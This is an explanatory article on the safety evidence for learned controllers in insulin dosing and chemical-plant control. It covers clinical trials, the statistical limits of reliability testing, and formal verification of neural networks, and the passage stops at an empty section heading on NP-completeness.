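# Provable correctness and root-cause analysis for learned controllers in medical dosing and industrial control

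## Learned controllers and the systems they run

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system and adjusts it to keep it near a target, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote the rule that turns measurements into adjustments, and they could explain what each part was for. In a learned controller, a training program sets the numbers that define the rule, using recorded data or trial and error, and nobody chooses them individually. Researchers have tested learned controllers on insulin pumps, and one has run part of a chemical plant since 2022. Mistakes in either job can injure people, so the makers need good reason to believe the controller is safe before it is used, with a mathematical proof where possible, and a way to find the cause if it still does harm.

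Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. In automated insulin delivery, the plant is the body of a person with diabetes, usually type 1, in which the pancreas no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. The review *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that the algorithm recomputes the delivery rate every few minutes. This is called a closed loop because each dose changes the patient's glucose, and the next dose depends on the new measurement. Errors are harder to judge in a closed loop than in a program that handles each input separately, because a dose that is too large at noon alters every measurement for hours afterwards.

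The industrial example is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses one to purify butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. Steam and waste heat drive the separation, and product quality falls if the liquid in the column strays too far from a set level. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to maintain that level by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

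### A written rule and a trained network

The classic hand-written rule is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. If e is the gap between measured glucose and its target, the insulin rate is

rate = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (how fast e is changing)

where Kp, Ki and Kd are three numbers that an engineer tunes. The proportional term responds to the gap as it stands. The integral term grows for as long as a gap persists, and so removes an offset that the proportional term alone would leave. The derivative term raises the dose while glucose is climbing and cuts it while glucose is falling, before the gap itself has grown large. The MiniMed 780G, a commercial insulin system, uses a PID algorithm that also takes account of "insulin on board" (insulin from earlier doses that is still active), according to *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. If a patient on a plain PID controller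 goes low after every steep rise, an engineer has an obvious suspect in Kd.

PID only reacts to measured errors, while model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead. MPC uses equations for the plant to predict the result of each possible series of doses, picks the series with the best predicted result, applies its first dose and then starts again. This helps with insulin because both the sensor and the infusion under the skin work with a delay. MPC has to solve an optimization problem at every step, and *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists the computing load among the method's limits. Although MPC is more complicated than PID, people still write its equations, which describe named quantities, and its scoring formula, which they base on what they want the controller to achieve.

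A neural network computes its output from weighted sums. Take one far smaller than any in use, with invented weights. Its inputs are x1, the glucose above target in tens of milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and x2, the change over the last five minutes in mg/dL. Two "hidden units" each form a weighted sum, add a constant and apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

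h1 = max(0, 0.5 × x1 + 0.3 × x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, −0.4 × x1 + 0.6 × x2 + 0.5)

dose = 0.4 × h1 + 0.2 × h2 + 0.1 units per hour

With glucose 40 mg/dL above target and rising by 5, x1 is 4 and x2 is 5, so h1 is 2.5, h2 is 1.9 and the dose is 1.48 units per hour. At the same glucose with no rise, h1 is 1, the ReLU changes the sum inside h2 from −1.1 to zero, and the dose falls to 0.5 units per hour. The dose follows one straight-line formula in the inputs as long as the same units stay above zero, and the formula changes when a unit switches on or off. Two units allow at most four formulas and a hundred allow up to 2^100, although many of those combinations never occur. Larger networks stack several layers of units, and each layer uses the outputs of the previous one as its inputs.

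Training finds the network's weights, and controller designers mostly do it in one of two ways. In imitation learning, they run an existing controller many times, record what it did in each situation, and adjust the weights step by step to reduce the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the recorded ones. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses the term only when the trained network is then used as it is in place of the original controller. The usual motive is speed, since a few thousand multiplications take less time than solving an optimization problem.

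A learned controller can outperform the type of controller it was trained to imitate when both have only sensor readings. In *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller (MPC) that had complete information about a simulated patient, including quantities that no sensor measures. The network learned to compute doses directly from sensor readings, and it consistently outperformed an MPC that had to estimate the hidden quantities.

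Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The designers write a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome, and the training program tries actions, usually on a simulator, and adjusts the controller to favour those that earn more reward over time. The designers' intentions enter mainly through that formula. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped to develop the algorithm on the ENEOS column, called the design of the reward function the key to the method in a statement published by Yokogawa (2023). When something goes wrong later, an investigator can give a suspect input to both an imitating network and its teacher and compare the two doses. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no teacher to compare it with, so the investigator has only the reward score.

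### The neural-net artificial pancreas

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate the university's own model predictive control (MPC) algorithm for insulin. They used about 4.5 million simulated days of the MPC's operation, covering many kinds of patient and behaviour. They then compared the two systems in a randomized crossover trial. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours, in random order, while staying in a hotel and keeping to their daily routines as closely as they could.

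The main measure was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomized trials, reports time in range of 86.08% with the network and 87.25% with the MPC, an adjusted difference of 0.63 percentage points. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.88% with the network and 1.79% with the MPC. The network computed a dose in 1.4 milliseconds and the MPC in 8.3, which matters for a pump with a weak processor. The researchers recorded no adverse events.

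The team also made a comparison in the background that is more informative than the glucose figures. Both algorithms ran at the same time on the same inputs, and the average absolute difference between their doses was 0.031 units per hour. This is good evidence that the network copies the MPC faithfully in ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence about unusual conditions, because a small average is compatible with a rare large difference, and fifteen people in a hotel are unlikely to have produced many unusual conditions. The trial was also too small to establish formally that the network is no worse than the MPC.

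The same university then shrank the network to fit existing pump hardware. Its system, AIDANET, is meant to run fully closed-loop, without users announcing meals. The new network takes 11 Kb of storage, down from about 3,500 Kb. If Kb means kilobytes and each weight takes four bytes, 11 Kb holds about 2,800 weights. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested AIDANET in six adults, who spent a week on it and a week on their usual care while living at home as normal. Time in range was 66.4% on AIDANET and 63.3% on usual care, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% and 0.9% respectively, but six people are too few for either difference to mean much.

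Rodrigues and colleagues also compared the miniature network's small automatic doses with those of the original algorithm. The doses differed by less than 0.0317 units in 99% of cases. They were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, which is reassuring because extra insulin is most dangerous in that range. The remaining 1% of doses differed by more, and at one dose every five minutes, that would be about three a day.

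Larger trials have followed. The conference abstract *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* describes a test of AIDANET in 34 adults and adolescents at three sites. Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues (2026) later published a multicentre randomized trial, *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System*. A further home trial, with 40 adults planned, began in September 2025, and Clinical Trials Finder lists it as recruiting under the title *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*.

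No approved insulin system appears to use a neural network to set the dose, judging by published descriptions of commercial algorithms, though some product may contain a small learned component. *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes* lists three families of algorithm in use: PID, MPC and fuzzy logic, which blends hand-written rules for conditions such as "glucose is high and rising". The US Food and Drug Administration has approved Control-IQ, an earlier University of Virginia design, for people aged two and over. The university's neural-network system is separate, and the university wrote in 2024 that it needed more research before patients could use it. The established benefit of automated insulin delivery does not depend on learned dosing. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a pooled analysis of 65 randomized trials with 3,623 participants,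 in which such systems raised time in range by 11.74%.

### A distillation column since 2022

In 2018, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, and the Nara Institute developed Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs few learning trials (Yokogawa, 2022). The word "kernel" and the abstract of *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), which covers a sister algorithm, suggest that FKDPP is not a neural network. Kernel methods work from measures of similarity between situations. FKDPP is still a learned controller because its behaviour is set by training rather than by an engineer.

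ENEOS Materials chose the butadiene column because conventional control had failed there. The engineers first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual number of learning trials as about 30. For six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators who accepted them entered the valve settings by hand. Then, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it controlled the valves itself for 35 days, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. ENEOS and Yokogawa formally adopted it in March 2023, after it had run for almost another year through outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C. They report that it uses 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had operated for more than four years, through regular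 shutdowns, and ENEOS attributes no problems to the model.

The existing protections stayed in place throughout. Rule-based limits constrain the controller's output. The main control system's alarms and interlocks remain active, and the interlocks force equipment into a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Operators can switch the learned controller off and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS, at a Yokogawa conference. The four-year record therefore reflects the controller and these protections together, and nobody has published how often limits restricted its output or operators intervened.

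Nearly all of this information comes from Yokogawa or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The accounts disagree on whether the controller changed partway through, which matters because a long record is weaker evidence if it did. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model stayed in use after maintenance work changed the plant. However, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version of the model started up in April 2022, after the shutdown.

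The algorithm has also spread beyond Yokkaichi. In PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a vendor describes an FKDPP model in another plant's control system, with a simulator based on two years of process history.

### Faults, failures and integrity levels

Safety engineers distinguish faults, failures and hazards. A fault is a defect in a system, a failure is an event in which the system does not do what it should, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which a neural network detected meals from glucose readings and triggered meal doses. The network detected 83.3% of meals, but 16.6% of its detections were false. In a false detection, the fault is in the weights that classify some other rise in glucose as a meal. The failure is a meal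 dose for someone who has not eaten. The hazard is insulin in the body with no food to match it, and the potential harm is dangerously low blood glucose. A fault can remain in a system for years without causing a failure, and most failures cause no harm.

Faults also differ in origin. Random faults come from wear and breakage, such as a corroded valve or a failed memory chip. Systematic faults are part of the design and cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them recur. A learned controller's weights do not wear out, so any fault in the controller itself, rather than in the hardware that runs it, is systematic.

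The distinction matters for the grades that industry uses. The international standard IEC 61508 assigns a safety integrity level, or SIL, to a safety function, meaning an action that exists to prevent a hazard, such as an interlock that cuts off the steam when the pressure in a column passes a limit. For functions that work continuously or that the plant needs more than once a year, the level sets a target for dangerous failures per hour:

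| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure, on average, in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

Engineers can estimate these rates for hardware from records of component failures, but no such records exist for a flaw in a set of weights. The standard deals with systematic faults mainly by prescribing how people design and check the system, which assumes that someone can examine the design and follow the reasoning behind it.

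Examining a learned controller explains little about its behavior. In the small network above, doubling the three numbers inside h1 and halving the 0.4 that multiplies it in the dose formula leaves every dose unchanged. A single weight, unlike Kd, therefore has no purpose of its own, and a real network has thousands of weights. In *Towards safe and robust neural network controllers at CERN*, which covers the particle-physics laboratory's accelerators and industrial facilities, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2025) similarly contrast model-based control, which is predictable by construction, with neural networks, which are known to behave unpredictably on some inputs.

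During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The project team had trained the model further whenever its behaviour was hard to explain, but it judged that behaviour by comparing the model's actions with plant data and the team's knowledge of the process. Engineers can keep testing a learned controller this way, but nobody can read from its weights why it acts as it does.

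## What testing can show about rare failures

Engineers who cannot interpret a controller's weights can still run it and count how often it fails. This works well for failures that happen every week. But if a failure must almost never happen, confirming that it is rare enough takes an infeasible amount of testing, whether or not the software is learned.

### Three divided by the hours

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli set out a simple model of software failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program handles K inputs an hour, and each input has the same small chance p of triggering a fault. The chance of running n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^(Kn), which is almost exactly e^(−λn), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

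Suppose that a test has run for n hours with no failure. The tester wants to know how high λ could be before such a clean run would be surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

If a controller runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. At any higher rate, more than 95% of tests of this length would have produced at least one failure.

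The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show that a device fails less often than that, setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁷ gives n = 30 million hours of testing without a failure. One device would need about 3,400 years, while a fleet of 100,000 would need 300 hours each. If one failure occurs during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n and the test has to run for 47 million hours in total. The target is less strict than it sounds, because 100,000 devices running all year at that rate would still have about 88 dangerous failures.

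The same formula shows that the existing records of learned controllers can establish little about rare failures. The table assumes that none of these records contains a dangerous failure.

| Record | Hours | Rules out failures more frequent than about one in |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia network, 15 adults for 20 hours | 300 | 100 hours (4 days) |
| AIDANET, six adults for a week | 1,008 | 336 hours (2 weeks) |
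| Yokkaichi column, four years without a break | 35,000 | 12,000 hours (16 months) |
| Needed for the target above | 30 million | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

### Why fleet hours are worth less than they look

A company can collect evidence from a fleet of 100,000 devices only after selling them, so the people who supply the evidence are already exposed to the risk. Three hundred hours per user is also too short to cover a whole winter or pregnancy. The formula counts only failures that someone recognises, so if a controller error causes low glucose overnight and the user blames the previous day's exercise, the failure may go uncounted.

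Past operating hours are also weak evidence of how reliable a controller will be in a new kind of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Ten million hours with adults therefore reveal little about reliability with toddlers, and the same is true of hours with one glucose sensor when a different one replaces it.

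Software changes do similar damage to test evidence. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a safety-critical program. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time, so the count of running time starts again from near zero. An engineer can sometimes show that a change to ordinary code affects only one module, but retraining can alter every weight in a model. If a new model did take over at Yokkaichi after the 35-day run, that run is evidence about the previous model.

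### An old result about ordinary software

Butler and Finelli were considering aircraft, where a typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is one failure in about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. They found that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. Someone who claims a typical life of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must already have believed that figure before the test began.

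One way people have tried to get round this is to find faults, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. The returns diminish because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Three networks trained on the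 same data would probably do no better, since the same cases would be missing from their training.

Some industries responded by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support that figure, and other equipment has to supply the remaining protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

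These limits on testing were found for ordinary software, so they are not unique to learned controllers. But a learned controller lacks most of the other evidence available for ordinary software. Reviewers can read ordinary code line by line and trace each part to a requirement. Designers can keep it simple and reuse modules with a long record. Together, these sources of evidence give more confidence than a set of weights does, though Littlewood and Strigini thought that each adds only a modest amount. For example, if a development method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten and nothing else is known, there is still about an 8% chance that the eleventh will fall short.

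Learned controllers have one small advantage here. Littlewood and Strigini stress that ordinary software can jump from right to wrong between neighbouring inputs, so a pass on one input implies nothing about the next. A ReLU network's output is continuous, although it can change very steeply, and the code around the network can still be discontinuous.

### Equal scores, different controllers

Testing a learned controller may also fail to identify which controller the training produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on data like the training data.

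A toy case shows how this happens. Let x1 again be glucose above target and x2 its recent rise, and suppose that the two were always equal in the training data. The rules "dose = 0.2 × x1", "dose = 0.1 × x1 + 0.1 × x2" and "dose = 0.2 × x2" then fit the data equally well, so which one the controller learns depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights (set by a "seed"). For a patient whose glucose is high and steady, with x1 at 4 and x2 at zero, the three rules give 0.8, 0.4 and 0 units per hour.

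D'Amour and colleagues showed the effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage. The ten performed almost alike on 3,712 ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models assigned nearly identical risks to images from the four familiar camera types but clearly different risks to images from the fifth. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 50 copies of an object-recognition network. Accuracy varied 24 times as much on heavily pixelated pictures as on clean ones, and a copy's score on clean pictures did not predict its score on pixelated ones.

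Later work has found the same thing in controllers. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learned in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. With some random seeds, the robot learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it at a better angle. This worked in simulation but was prone to failure on real hardware. The researchers trained several controllers, added random errors to their movements and kept the one that coped best. Coping with these errors correlated well with performance on the real robot.

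*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing the differences between training runs. The method keeps a controller's choice of action more random wherever two internal estimates of future reward disagree, so that separate runs do not settle early on different behaviours. Across 18 control tasks, it reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100, with some extra training. This would make debugging easier, since a developer could tell the effect of a change from the effect of a new random seed. Consistency does not make the behaviour safe, because all the runs can have the same fault.

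A clinical trial of a dosing controller therefore tests one set of weights. If the Virginia team retrained its network with the same program and data, the new network could match the old one through 20 hours in a hotel but behave differently during a stomach illness. Variation between training runs also makes comparisons of average performance less reliable. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models whose accuracy shifts by about one percentage point from seed to seed. In these simulations, a one-point lead left more than a 5% chance that the leading method was actually worse, however many test images there were. They estimated the shift from small datasets and expect it to shrink with larger ones.

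In practice, developers can use stress tests to check stated requirements that average scores do not cover, though these tests catch only the problems someone thought to look for. A developer can score children separately from adults, test with a different sensor, or raise one glucose reading while keeping every other input the same and check that the dose does not fall. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports a check of this last kind on a prostate-cancer risk model.

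### Simulated patients

Simulation can supply enough hours of testing. Thirty million hours is 1.25 million days, and the Virginia team simulated 4.5 million days for training alone. At one dose every five minutes, 30 million hours would require 360 million doses, which the network could compute in about six days at 1.4 milliseconds each, although simulating the patients would take longer. Butler and Finelli noted, as an exception, that very high reliability is measurable in theory for a slow system that engineers can test much faster than real time, but they set such systems aside as outside their subject.

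The standard simulator for type 1 diabetes comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It represents a patient as a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the gut, blood and tissues, and its 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children differ in the constants of those equations. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin algorithms. A team with good simulated results could therefore skip animal trials, but it still had to run human studies.

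Some statistical methods use more information from each simulated run than whether it passed or failed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys one that uses near misses. A tester runs the controller for K nights, records the lowest glucose of each, and chooses an acceptable chance of error δ. The tester then ranks the nights from safest to worst and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next night will be no worse than that one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 19 nights and δ = 5%, the position is 19, so the worst night sets the bound. If its lowest reading was 74 mg/dL, the next night stays at or above 74 with at least 95% probability. The tester doesn't need to know how the controller works, but a δ of one in 10 million requires about 10 million nights, and the next night must come from the same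 distribution as the others.

Simulation is weakest on that last condition. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the check that decides whether a run has passed. For insulin the check is fairly easy, since a glucose level below 54 mg/dL is dangerous whatever caused it. The patient is harder to simulate. A simulation includes illness, exercise and blocked infusion tubes only if someone adds them, and that person has to guess how often they occur and how severe they are.

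In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), controllers that respected safety limits on the virtual patients used in training often broke them on new virtual patients, across types of diabetes and age groups. Kwon, Lamp and Feng built a simulator on the Virginia–Padova models and trained the controllers with eight reinforcement-learning methods that include explicit safety limits. The controllers recommended meal doses and food, but did not set a pump's background rate. The new patients still followed the same family of equations as the training patients, and real patients may not.

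The problem is worse for a controller trained and tested on the same simulator, because any error in the simulator affects both training and testing, so the tests can miss the failures it causes. The peg-dropping robot is an example.

### Searching for the rare failure

Nearly all the days in a random simulation are uneventful, so developers can use a search program to find bad ones. The program varies meal sizes, meal times and sensor errors, and keeps adjusting them to lower the day's minimum glucose. If glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, the developers have a counterexample, a specific day that they can replay and study. A refined version of the search penalizes improbable disturbances, so that it favours plausible failures over ones that require, say, six dinners in an hour.

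A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The program may have stopped in the wrong region, and no equivalent of the 3/n formula applies, because the days it tried are not a random sample. Littlewood and Strigini similarly thought that stress testing ordinary software was much more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability.

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of rare failures. The tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If a combination of illness and sensor error occurs on one day in 10 million, and the simulator produces it on one day in 100, each failure on such a day counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A few thousand simulated days can then replace hundreds of millions. But the weights depend on how often the combination really occurs, which is usually a guess for rare combinations.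 If the estimate of one in 10 million is ten times too low, so is the resulting failure rate. The result also omits any kind of failure that the sampling never reaches, yet still looks precise.

### The comparison with drugs

Medicine has long accepted treatments without knowing how they work, as the philosopher Alex London argued in a 2019 essay on black-box medical decisions. Aspirin relieved pain for about seventy years before anyone understood its mechanism, and the action of lithium in bipolar disorder is still unclear. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concluded that medicine should ask for careful evidence that a system performs well, but should not insist on an explanation of how it does so.

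The 3/n formula strengthens his point. A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no case of some severe reaction can't rule out a rate of one case in 1,000. Regulators still approve the drug and watch for rare harms after it goes on sale. The alternative to a learned controller is also imperfect. People who dose insulin by hand have episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, and delaying a better system harms people too. Littlewood and Strigini themselves accept that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk where human surgeons often fail.

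Drugs meet patients, diseases and other drugs that no trial included, so it is a weak reply to say that controllers differ from drugs because they meet an open-ended range of situations. The other part of the usual reply is stronger, which is that makers revise a controller often, while a drug is one fixed molecule. Makers could answer this by freezing the weights and treating each retrained version as a new product, and rules for software changes already push them some way towards that.

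Two other differences seem more important. Every copy of a controller has the same faults, so a new sensor or a clock change could trigger a fault in thousands of pumps on one night, before anyone can react. Also, nobody can work out everything a molecule might do in a human body, but a network is a known formula, so its makers can calculate limits on its output. London argues against requiring an explanation. A proof that the dose never exceeds a safe limit doesn't explain why the network chose a particular dose, so his argument gives no reason to do without such a proof.

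On this reading, trials are good enough evidence that a learned controller improves average glucose, but poor evidence that it will not cause a rare disaster. The analogy with drug trials is even weaker for a chemical plant. A drug company can enrol thousands of consenting patients, but ENEOS has only one butadiene column at Yokkaichi, and an accident there could injure people who never agreed to a test.

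## Proving a property of the neural network alone

Proving a limit on a network's output starts with a precise question. For the two-unit dosing network described earlier, the question might be whether the dose always stays below 4 units per hour while glucose is 0 to 100 mg/dL above target and changes by at most 10 mg/dL in five minutes. In the network's units, x1 lies between 0 and 10 and x2 between −10 and 10. These ranges form a rectangle (a "box" when there are more inputs) containing infinitely many points, so testing cannot cover them all.

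The box and the limit make a specification, a precise statement of what the network must or must not do. Formal verification means proving that the network meets the specification at every point in the box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the task as F(x) > 0 for all x in the box. In this example, F(x) is 4 − dose(x). The program that does this, called a verifier, can finish by finding a counterexample, which is a point in the box where F(x) is zero or less, or by proving that there is none.

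A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which wastes effort but doesn't mislead anyone, whereas an unsound one can produce a false proof that a dangerous controller is safe.

A smaller network makes the methods easier to follow. Let

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), with x between 0 and 1

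and try to prove that y ≤ 0.6. A person can see that y is the distance between x and 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.5. A verifier has to get there by general rules that also work on networks nobody can picture.

### Exact encodings

Apart from its ReLUs, the network consists of linear equations, and computers can quickly solve linear equations and inequalities with thousands of variables. The standard method is the simplex algorithm, which Guy Katz and colleagues extended in 2017 to create Reluplex. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output h, and at first leaves out the rule that h = max(0, z). In the example, a first solution with y above 0.6 might set x to 0.2 and h1 to 0.7, although x − 0.5 is then negative and h1 should be zero. Reluplex corrects the pairs that violate the rule one at a time. If the same pair keeps violating it, Reluplex splits the problem into a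 case where the neuron is off (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) and a case where it is on (z ≥ 0 and h = z). Marabou, a later tool from largely the same group, develops this approach further.

Mixed-integer programming reaches the same end with a switch d for each neuron, which must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0

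h ≥ z

h ≤ u × d

h ≤ z − l × (1 − d)

The constraints force h to equal z when d = 1 and zero when d = 0. In the example, both values of z lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the two switches have four possible settings. Two settings allow y to reach 0.5, and the other two are possible only at x = 0.5, where y is zero. No setting allows y to exceed 0.6, so the property holds.

Both methods are sound and complete, apart from rounding errors, but they become slow on larger networks. Li and colleagues, who develop a rival tool called α,β-CROWN, attribute this mainly to the methods' limited ability to use graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of similar calculations at once. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks.

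### Bounds instead of exact answers

Bound propagation calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain the exact answer, without finding the answer itself. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. In the example, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The second ReLU has the same range, so the sum is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.6, because interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if both could occur at the same x. The first ReLU reaches 0.5 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is 0.

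CROWN, published in 2018, keeps track of x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. When a neuron's input can be negative or positive, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range:

h ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, this gives h1 ≤ 0.5x for the first ReLU and h2 ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property.

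The lower line is h ≥ a × z, where a can be any number from 0 to 1, and the choice of a affects how tight the bound on y is. With a = 1 for the first ReLU and a = 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x − 0.5, which falls to −0.5 at x = 0. With equal values of a, it is y ≥ 0, the best possible. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to a step that automatically tunes these slopes to tighten the final bound.

In a network with several layers, the program substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a single linear function of the inputs. A linear function over a box always reaches its worst case at a corner, so finding the worst case takes little more than one multiplication per input.

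Linear bounds happen to be exact here, but they rarely are. In the dosing network, interval bounds give h1 ≤ 7 and h2 ≤ 6.5, so the dose is at most 4.2 units per hour, which isn't tight enough to prove that it stays below 4. Linear bounds give a maximum of about 3.9, which is. The true maximum is 3.4, so the dose also stays below 3.5, but neither method could prove that in one pass over the whole box.

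### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound closes that gap. The verifier computes a bound for the whole box, and if the bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts it proves safe and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample.

Even the crude interval method can prove that y ≤ 0.6 if the verifier splits the example's input range at x = 0.5. On the left half, x − 0.5 is never positive, so the first ReLU outputs 0. The second outputs at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. The same bound holds on the right half, where the two ReLUs swap roles.

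Much of the skill in designing a verifier lies in choosing where to split, because a poor choice creates more work. After a split at 0.25, the left part still gives y ≤ 0.5, but the right part, from 0.25 to 1, gives only y ≤ 0.75 and needs another split.

Verifiers can split a range of inputs, as here, or split a neuron into its on and off cases. Splitting neurons is guaranteed to finish, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula whose maximum the verifier can calculate exactly. Adding branch and bound to an incomplete method can therefore make it complete.

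The drawback is that each neuron whose state the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so 10 undecided neurons allow about a thousand cases and 50 allow about 10^15. The example has two undecided neurons and four possible cases, but splitting at 0.5 decides both neurons at once and leaves only two cases. Good bounds also reduce the number of cases to check, because they decide many neurons in advance and settle whole groups of cases together. Modern tools also process many cases in parallel. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of sub-boxes at a time on one GPU.

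### What NP-completeness implies

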